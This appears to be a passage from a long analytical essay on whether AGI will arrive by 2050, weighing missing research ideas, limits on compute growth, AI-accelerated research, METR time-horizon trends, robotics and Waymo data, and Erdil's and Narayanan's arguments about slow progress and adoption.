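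In July GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the same game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so OpenAI switched on settings that kept it and summarised older material. Chollet replied that settings open to every customer are fair and that only software built for the test is off limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A lack of memory therefore explains part of what had looked like the lack of a world model.

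The games are flat grids with a few rules, so they don't show whether a model can predict what happens when someone overloads a shelf. LeCun may still be right about that. But his remedy, like LLMs, is a form of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks.

Marcus argues that neural networks will stay unreliable until developers combine them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as algebra does. Unreliability matters most in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't notice its mistakes will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. Astra still often guesses, so the problem remains.

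In mathematics, though, people have more or less done what Marcus recommended. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, where an ordinary program checks every step, so Claude's unreliability no longer mattered once the proof had passed. Faisal also credits the ARC contest results partly to symbolic reasoning. Marcus can fairly say he was right about what neural networks needed. But if this was the missing idea, finding it did not take decades, and the hard job now is extending it to tasks that no program can check.

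### How long do new ideas take?

If the critics are right that LLMs are a dead end, the case against AGI by 2050 depends on how long it will take to find a replacement. Three advances stand out in the recent history of AI, with gaps of five and seven years between them. Deep networks began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, the transformer (the design behind LLMs) appeared in 2017, and reasoning models arrived in 2024.

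The best-known case that a replacement for LLMs could come soon is *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. LLMs are nine years old, so he gives the next advance of that size a median of nine more years and a 25% chance of coming within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within five.

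These figures use the rule that, after a wait of m years, the chance of an advance in the next n years is n / (m + n). For the 24 years to the end of 2050, the chance is 24/33, or 73%, for an advance as big as LLMs, and 24/40, or 60%, for one as big as deep learning.

These numbers deserve little weight because they come from nearly the same reasoning as Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejected as a way to estimate when AGI will come. The Riemann hypothesis shows how badly such a rule can fail. In June 2025 it had been open for 166 years, and the formula would have given it less than a 1% chance of being settled by November 2026.

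A sceptic can also use Alexander's own list of landmarks against him. The list has no entries between 1967, his date for multi-layer networks, and 2010, and another 43-year gap would last until well after 2050. A repeat seems unlikely, because computers were very slow for most of that period and few people worked on neural networks, but it can't be ruled out.

Alexander also argues that companies have no reason to gamble on a new approach while LLMs keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried out existing proposals, and then more progress. Something like this happened in 2024 and 2025, when making models bigger began to disappoint and companies turned to reasoning models. But reasoning models grew out of a trick that researchers had known since 2022. If nobody has proposed the next idea yet, money and attention will speed up the search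 but won't guarantee how long it takes.

One reader who replied on Astral Codex Ten had thought that nobody could predict how long it would take to overcome Byrnes's problem, but wrote that the essay was influencing this view, especially its point that companies would all start looking for new ideas at once if scaling stopped working. The same reader thought LLMs were bad at "hyperpolation", a jump in a direction absent from the existing data, which new ideas may require. Another reader answered that people are bad at it too.

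Byrnes's stronger reason for thinking the idea can be found is that the human brain already uses it. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, so he expects the basic learning method to be fairly simple. But neuroscientists have studied the cortex for generations and still have no working theory of it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* concluded that without LLMs there is no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years.

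Another commenter argued that researchers can now afford to experiment with roughly as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. He estimated that training a model at that scale cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. He thought this and similar reasons justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, ignoring LLMs. At that rate, the chance over 24 years is 1 − 0.75²·⁴, or about 50%.

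### How many ideas are missing?

A simple model shows what a sceptic has to assume. Suppose that missing ideas are found at random, one every eight years on average, so that people should expect to find three in the next 24 years. The chance of finding exactly k of them in that time is then e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k! (the Poisson distribution). The chance of finding fewer than three is 42%, which leaves 58% for three or more. The chance of finding five or more is 18%.

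| Average wait per idea | One needed | Three needed | Five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 99% | 86% | 52% |
| 8 years | 95% | 58% | 18% |
| 12 years | 86% | 32% | 5% |
| 24 years | 63% | 8% | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks one idea is missing will find it hard to justify "probably not by 2050". To justify "almost certainly not" (below 5%), they would have to believe that such ideas arrive about once every 470 years. If ideas arrive every eight years on average, seven would have to be missing for the probability to fall below 5%. A sceptic therefore has to argue that many ideas are missing or that they are very rare. One discovery could close several of the gaps listed above, so those gaps may not each need a separate idea. For example, a system that kept learning from the results of its actions would satisfy Byrnes and Sutton, and perhaps LeCun.

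Forecasters who are unsure how many ideas are missing should average over the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that no new ideas are needed, 30% that one is, 30% that three are and 20% that five are. If one idea arrives every eight years on average, her chance that all the ideas exist by the end of 2050 is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 70%, even though she is 80% sure that current methods won't be enough.

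The model leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

- A new idea takes time to develop. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and if the last idea has to arrive five years before the end of 2050, the chance of finding three falls from 58% to 42%. Alexander thinks the wait would now be shorter, since most of those five years went into scaling up and the data centres already exist.
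- The model finds ideas in a single stream. If separate teams work on three gaps at once, and each gap takes eight years on average, the chance of closing all three is 0.95³, or 86%.
- The rate might change. More people work on AI each year, and AI itself now does some of the research, but later ideas may be harder to find.
- Eight years is roughly the spacing of ideas that improved AI, and these may be easier to find than the particular ones AGI needs.

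The last point is the sceptic's strongest, because nobody can observe how often the right kind of idea turns up if no one has found it yet. But that uncertainty doesn't justify an extreme figure such as one in 470 years either.

### Treating a gap as permanent

The careless version of this argument assumes that AI will never do what it can't do now. In May 2026 a sceptic could truthfully say that no leading model scored even 1% on games that ordinary people solve without instructions. Four months later Astra scored 62.7%. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gave a better assessment of the same test by considering the trend as well as the current score. He called 7.8% scandalously bad compared with a person's score but scandalously good compared with the 0.43% of three months before, and noted that if the trend continued, models would reach the maximum score by the end of the year.

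People who expect AGI by 2050 make the opposite error when they assume that AI will master continual learning within months because it beat ARC-AGI-3 that quickly. Companies knew what the ARC games looked like and could train their models on similar ones. Nobody has built an equally clear test of whether an AI gets better at a job over a year, so continual learning is harder to train for and success is harder to recognise.

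Another careless step is to treat doubt about LLMs as doubt about AGI. Byrnes complains that many people think either that LLMs will reach AGI in the next couple of years or that the whole idea is hype, as though nothing could happen in the 2030s or 2040s. Claims that no learning system could ever reach AGI are separate, because they rest on supposed proofs rather than on the faults of today's models. Sceptics can safely quote LeCun to show that LLMs have faults, but his views don't support "no AGI by 2050". In 2024 he estimated that AGI would take up to a decade, and he would have to be wrong by at least sixteen years for that claim to hold.

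## Will the growth in computing power run out first?

Even if AGI requires no new ideas, only a much bigger version of today's AI, building it might take far more computing power than anyone has. AI companies can't keep adding computing power at the present rate because money, electricity and chips are limited, so growth will likely slow around the early 2030s. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that AGI will exist by 2050, but how much it lowers the probability depends on how fast AI improves after the slowdown.

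### Effective compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Better algorithms produce equally capable models with less of it, so researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute, as Epoch AI explains. If a new method needs only a third of the calculation, a training run that uses it has three times as much effective compute as actual compute.

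Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending on training grows about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year. Longer training runs count as spending here because they use the same chips for more months. They can't add much, since doubling a run's length only doubles its compute, and the trend already does that every 5.2 months.

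The contribution of algorithms is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, but it measures how much less compute later models need to match a level others have already reached. The leading companies have nobody ahead of them to copy, so the lower estimates probably apply better to them. Multiplying a fivefold yearly gain from compute by a threefold gain from algorithms gives growth in effective compute of about 15-fold a year.

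### Nine more years

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. On H100 chips, which each do 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and cost $2.50 an hour, the same run would cost about $350 million. Finishing it in three months would take about 63,000 chips.

The table extends this to 2035 at the current rate and at a slower one, assuming that chips keep improving by 49% a year in calculations per dollar and 40% a year in energy efficiency.

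| One training run in 2035 | Compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to 2026 | 100,000 times | 2 million times |
| Cost | $1 trillion | $19 trillion |
| Chips, counted as H100s | 6 billion | 120 billion |
| Power | 200 gigawatts | 4,000 gigawatts |

The power in the middle column is about 40% of average US electricity use, and the power in the last column is roughly what the whole world generates. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Companies probably have bigger runs that they haven't disclosed, and if so, all of these limits arrive sooner.

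Growth can continue for a few more years. In three months, Colossus 2 could do 24 times the computation used to train Grok 4, which is about two years of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year, although its owner also needs it for other work. Epoch expects the trends to last through 2030. If they continued to 2031, a training run that year would cost about $150 billion. If the run used a cluster for three months and the cluster's price were spread over two years, the cluster would cost eight times as much, or $1.2 trillion. This roughly agrees with Hastings-Woodhouse's limit of $1 trillion at about 2030.

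Chip factories set another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while that of the largest training runs grows fivefold. If both trends continued, the share of the world's new chips that a single run needs would double every year and rise about 500-fold by 2035. If a run needs 1% of new chips now, its 2035 equivalent would need five times the supply. Even 2.5-fold growth requires buyers to spend about 1.7 times as much each year, so a tenfold rise in spending would sustain it for only four or five years. Investors might stop paying earlier, which became easier to imagine when AI shares fell in autumn 2026.

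### What a slowdown does to the forecast

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing power, of which *Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best known, now centre on the 2030s. These forecasts treat the amount of compute needed for AGI as unknown, and the probability they give to AGI rises fastest when compute is growing fastest. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's point about the years after 2030, which is the strong version of the argument.

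A simple model shows how much a slowdown matters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the next 20 tenfold increases in effective compute a 3% chance of being the one that produces AGI. The remaining 40% covers the possibility that AGI needs even more compute or something else entirely. From 2027 to 2030, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which makes 4.7 tenfold increases and a 14% chance of AGI. After that, the answer depends on the slowdown:

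| From 2031 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Tenfold increases, 2031–2050 | Chance of AGI by end of 2050 | Same, if there is none by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15-fold | 23.5 | 60% | 53% |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 13.1 | 53% | 46% |
| Algorithms also slow to 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 7.0 | 35% | 25% |
| Chips and algorithms both slow to 1.2-fold | 1.44-fold | 3.2 | 24% | 11% |

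The yearly chance in the last row is about a seventh of what it was in the late 2020s, but twenty years at that rate still add about ten percentage points. Effective compute in that row still grows by 7.9 tenfold increases between now and 2050, compared with about 8.2 in the seven years between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, at 15-fold a year.

The 3% is a guess, and a sceptic can choose a smaller number. To get below 5% by 2050 in the last row, she would have to give each tenfold increase a chance of about 0.6%. She could defend that if she thinks AI lacks something other than compute, but then her forecast depends on missing ideas rather than on the limits to compute.

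### Can AI research make up the difference?

The second row of the table assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year after spending stops growing. If AI doubled the pace of research on algorithms, they would improve ninefold a year (3 × 3). With chips improving 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year, almost as fast as now. This depends on whether AI can speed up that research while the supply of chips is growing slowly.

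AI is already doing a good deal of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot with the kind of work:

- 79% for monitoring training runs
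- 35% for launching them
- 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. It also reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

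The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up overall progress, rather than just individual tasks, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

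Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. When a company doubles its pace while buying far more chips, we learn little about how fast it would progress if it couldn't buy more.

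Sceptics reply that experiments need compute however quickly AI writes the code for them. Suppose that thinking, coding and analysis take up 60% of a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%. If AI makes the first part five times faster, the project takes 0.6/5 + 0.4 = 0.52 of the original time, so it goes about 1.9 times faster. Even if AI makes the first part instantaneous, the project goes only 2.5 times faster.

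In an earlier report of the same name, from September, OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI also reports that in August it found that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments to run on those chips.

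Still, the ceiling of 2.5 could rise. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better judgement about which experiments to run would save more. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human researchers, less than a year away. That extrapolation leaves out the compute limit, which most needs testing. AI research will probably reduce the effect of a compute slowdown, but nobody yet has good evidence that it would fully offset one.

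### Time horizons

People on both sides look at METR's time horizon to judge whether progress is slowing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR paid skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they could. It gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

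A model with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because it finishes tasks several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies widely between two-hour tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the project, so a colleague who knew it well might need much less time.

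From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so in November it added longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

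Models did worse when the task called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some critics doubt METR's measurements. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in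 every variation of the analysis. The doubling time matters far more for a forecast about 2050, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time.

Naam's objection is more serious. From OpenAI's and Google's internal data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap would hardly matter for 2050, since a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings, or less than two years at the current pace. But by Naam's figures, OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. Those figures cover only a few months, during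 which researchers were changing which tasks they delegated. If the pattern holds for several years, it will be good evidence that AI is improving at ordinary work far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

### "Every exponential becomes a sigmoid"

Sceptics often dismiss charts like METR's by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. This is true, but without an estimate of when the curve will level off and how high, it applies equally well to a trend that flattens next month and to one that flattens long after AGI.

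*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, collects cases of people who wrongly predicted when a trend would level off. As birth rates fell steadily in some countries, the United Nations kept wrongly predicting that the decline was about to level off. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but growth continued at the same rate. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that the trend would slow. The next AI model released beat their forecast.

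METR doesn't fit sigmoids to its data, for a mathematical reason. A standard sigmoid is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that early part unchanged, as does raising the ceiling about a thousandfold and moving the midpoint ten doubling times later. Until the curve starts to bend, the data can't distinguish between these sigmoids, and small errors in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

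The level at which AI progress stops matters as much as the date. The airspeed record, one of Alexander's examples of a real sigmoid, rose through several generations of engines. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, far faster than any bird, when no government or company wanted to pay for anything faster. AI could likewise stop improving only after it has passed the level that AGI requires.

A plateau may also be temporary. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that this measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. During the plateau, OpenAI's models got better mainly through later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is partly a measurement artefact,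 and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

There is also no agreed scale on which to look for the bend. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a measure of AI ability on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does on a thermometer. Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The same progress is linear on Epoch's index and exponential on METR's horizon, so anyone who says "AI is growing exponentially" or "AI is levelling off" has to specify the scale.

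### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander advises modeling the causes of a trend if possible, as epidemiologists do when they work out how many people are left to infect. Someone who knows nothing about the causes should fall back on Lindy's law, which he also applied to new ideas. He dates the current trend in AI from 2019, so it is seven years old and has a median of seven more years to run. Under Lindy's law, the chance that it lasts at least another n years is 7 / (7 + n). The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts until the end of 2050 is 7/31, or 23%.

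The rule puts the burden on anyone who says the trend is about to stop. But it fails in several ways:

- It ignores what we do know. Lindy's law gives a 36% chance that the trend ends by the end of 2030. For training compute that is probably too low, given how close the limits on spending and chips are, and here the sceptic has the better case. In the same way, nobody should expect a 90-year-old to reach 180.
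- The start date is arbitrary. If the trend began with the deep networks of 2012, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/16, or about 13%. If it began with the reasoning models of 2024, it is 2/4, or 50%.
- It doesn't say what comes next. Growth in effective compute could fall from 15-fold to 4.5-fold a year, which would count as the end of the trend, and AI would still be improving quickly.

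People who expect AGI by 2050 make the opposite mistake when they extend a trend without asking what resources that would take. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2050, it would double about 80 times, and AI could complete tasks that would take a person far longer than the age of the universe.

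## Will physical work and slow adoption hold AGI back?

Sceptics often give two reasons to doubt AGI by 2050. AI might stay bad at physical work such as plumbing and nursing, even with enough computing power, and employers might take decades to use AI even if it became good at every job. Trouble with physical work can delay AGI if the definition includes that work, but slow adoption can't, because people can adopt AGI only after it exists.

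### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up a piece is harder than choosing a move that beats a grandmaster.

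Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, developed the idea in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The human genome holds at most about 400 megabytes of information, and storing the strengths of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, so people can't inherit their skills ready-made. Natural selection could only improve the brain's design and how it learns, and it did so most for abilities that are old and very important for survival. Nearly everyone is good at these, so they look easy. Erdil suggests that the wider the gap between the best people and the average person at a task, the sooner AI will probably take it over.

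On this basis, he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics, software engineering and digital art before the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists aren't in the protected group because, although they work in person, they don't need much dexterity.

A shortage of data is another explanation. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of what a plumber's hands feel and do. Collecting one is expensive. One contributor to the roboticists' forum thread *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* points out that anyone can develop software on a $2,000 laptop, while experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at perhaps $100,000. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks companies can solve the data shortage by paying people to record themselves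 working and training models on the recordings.

Mistakes also do more harm in the physical world. The driverless-taxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in the areas where it operates. A new system that was exactly as dangerous would have about a 5% chance of driving 14 million miles without such a crash (e^(−0.21 × 14) ≈ 0.05). So a developer needs roughly 14 million miles without a serious crash before the record is good evidence that its system is safer than human drivers. One car covering 50,000 miles a year would take about 280 years.

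Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts the paradox itself. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that it looks true because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. He also thinks it gives false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as an example until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Researchers had known most of the underlying ideas since the 1980s but had not yet run them on graphics chips.

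AI has since done very well at mathematics and programming, as Erdil expected. But evolution may not be the reason, because the same pattern could arise from how easily computers can check proofs and programs. The explanation matters for forecasts to 2050 because robots may need a new idea if evolution gave people a much better way of learning to move. If robots mainly lack data and safe places to practise, companies can buy both.

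### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of how fast AI can take over physical work, because Waymo publishes detailed figures. Early promises about such work were far too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which didn't happen. Yascha Mounk, the interviewer in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, recalls a now-famous Silicon Valley figure telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within 18 months.

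Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about three crashes with serious injuries, and the company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used public crash reports so that others could repeat it. A bigger limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). So the figures show that AI can drive more safely than people in some places, but not yet that it can drive everywhere people do.

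Waymo's robotaxi service is growing quickly from a small base. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. Uber (2026) reported 4.06 billion trips in the third quarter, including deliveries, or about 600 times Waymo's weekly rate. If Waymo's rides doubled every year, they would match Uber's current rate in about nine years.

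That calculation is easy to get wrong, though. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had grown 25-fold in two years, to 250,000 in April 2025, and estimated that they could reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued. Waymo reached about half that. It also loses money on many of its miles. In September it completed 1,528,823 rides in California, but nearly half its miles there carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The Alphabet division containing Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Joshua Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The finance chief of Lyft, which works with Waymo, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale, Sriram reports in *Lyft to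 expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.

Robots that handle objects are further behind. Factories use millions of robots, but most repeat fixed movements in spaces engineers arranged around them, and nobody sells a robot that can do a plumber's or a nurse's whole job.

A sceptic can reasonably point out that Waymo took more than 15 years to get from road tests to half a million rides a week, that driving is only one physical skill, and that only 24 years remain until the end of 2050. But companies can work on many skills at the same time, and most of Waymo's 15 years came before the AI of the 2020s.

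### Erdil's case for 2045

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that progress will be slower than most people in AI expect. His median estimate was that in about 20 years AI would be able to do every job that can be done remotely, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. That puts his median at about 2045, so someone who doubts AGI by 2050 can't simply cite him in support.

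No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil extrapolates from the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for remote work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual revenue had grown steadily, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. He expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

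Slowing growth changes the date a great deal. Nvidia's revenue has to double about seven times to reach $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes about 43% longer than the one before, all seven take about 26 years. If the first takes nine months, they take about 20. Erdil's main precedent for this slowdown is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

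The next step concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software faster and faster without many more chips. Erdil gives three reasons to doubt it:

- A researcher's job is full of messy details, so automating it may be no easier than automating remote work in general.
- Research also needs experiments and data, so faster thinking alone isn't enough.
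- Many important software improvements work only at large scale, so researchers need ever more computing power to discover them.

He admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He still gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, progress in algorithms will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, well short of tenfold.

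Finally, he assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. His reason is that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second per brain, all the brains in the world perform about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 1/2,000 of that. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the world's brainpower in 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a figure for the brain at least 100,000 times higher than his, which would make the date much later.

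One reply is that a company can train an AI once and run millions of copies, and can use it first to replace the most productive workers. Erdil agrees this will matter eventually. But he calculated in 2025 that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, roughly what the average person in the world produces, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out.

The slowdown he expects isn't visible everywhere yet. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Not all of that growth came from AI, and 18 months is too short to test a 20-year forecast.

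A more basic problem is that Erdil's methods measure how much AI the world uses. Nvidia could hardly earn $20 trillion a year until employers had given AI a large part of their remote work, and AI would need the computing power of eight billion brains only to do everyone's job at once. AGI exists once a single system can do the work, so by his own reasoning it would probably exist some years before his date.

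However, Erdil cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for only 46% of US wages. An AI that did all of them would need about 7% of the remaining work to pass half of all wages, and could probably get that from jobs such as teaching. Worldwide, the remote share is closer to 30% by his figures, so the AI would need more than a quarter of the rest. AGI could therefore do "most" work without robots that can fix a boiler, but not "all" work.

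### If physical work comes later

We can also use Erdil's forecast to estimate how much a delay in robotics would matter. Suppose that robots able to do most physical jobs arrive a fixed number of years after AI that can do all remote work. AGI that includes physical work will then exist by the end of 2050 only if the remote-work AI arrives at least that many years earlier. The 40% in the table assumes that Erdil's probability rises evenly between 2035 and 2045.

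| Delay for physical work | Remote-work AI needed by | Chance of both by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2045 | 50% |
| 10 years | 2040 | 40% |
| 15 years | 2035 | 30% |
| 25 years | 2025 | 0% |

A delay of 10 or 15 years is a good reason to say that AGI that includes physical work will probably not arrive by 2050, but it would take a delay of more than 20 years to justify saying that it almost certainly won't.

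Such a long delay is possible but hard to defend, because AI that could do all remote work could also design robots, write their software and run simulations. It would still have to wait for real-world tests and for factories to build the robots. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts have moved much earlier even for AGI questions whose criteria include robotics, so those forecasters don't seem to expect a long delay either.

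In a podcast that Epoch AI published as *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil gave a median of 2055 to 2060 for when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He thus expects AI to do all remote work before 2050 but to transform the economy only later. Quoting only one of his dates can make him sound like either a believer or a sceptic.

### AI as normal technology

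The best-known argument about slow adoption is by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and predict that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. In their account, AI has to go through four stages, each with its own speed limit:

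1. Researchers develop new methods and abilities, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn these into products. Programmers, for example, use coding agents rather than a bare language model.
3. Early users learn what the products are good for and change how they work.
4. Organisations, laws and whole industries adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be the slowest stage and to take decades.

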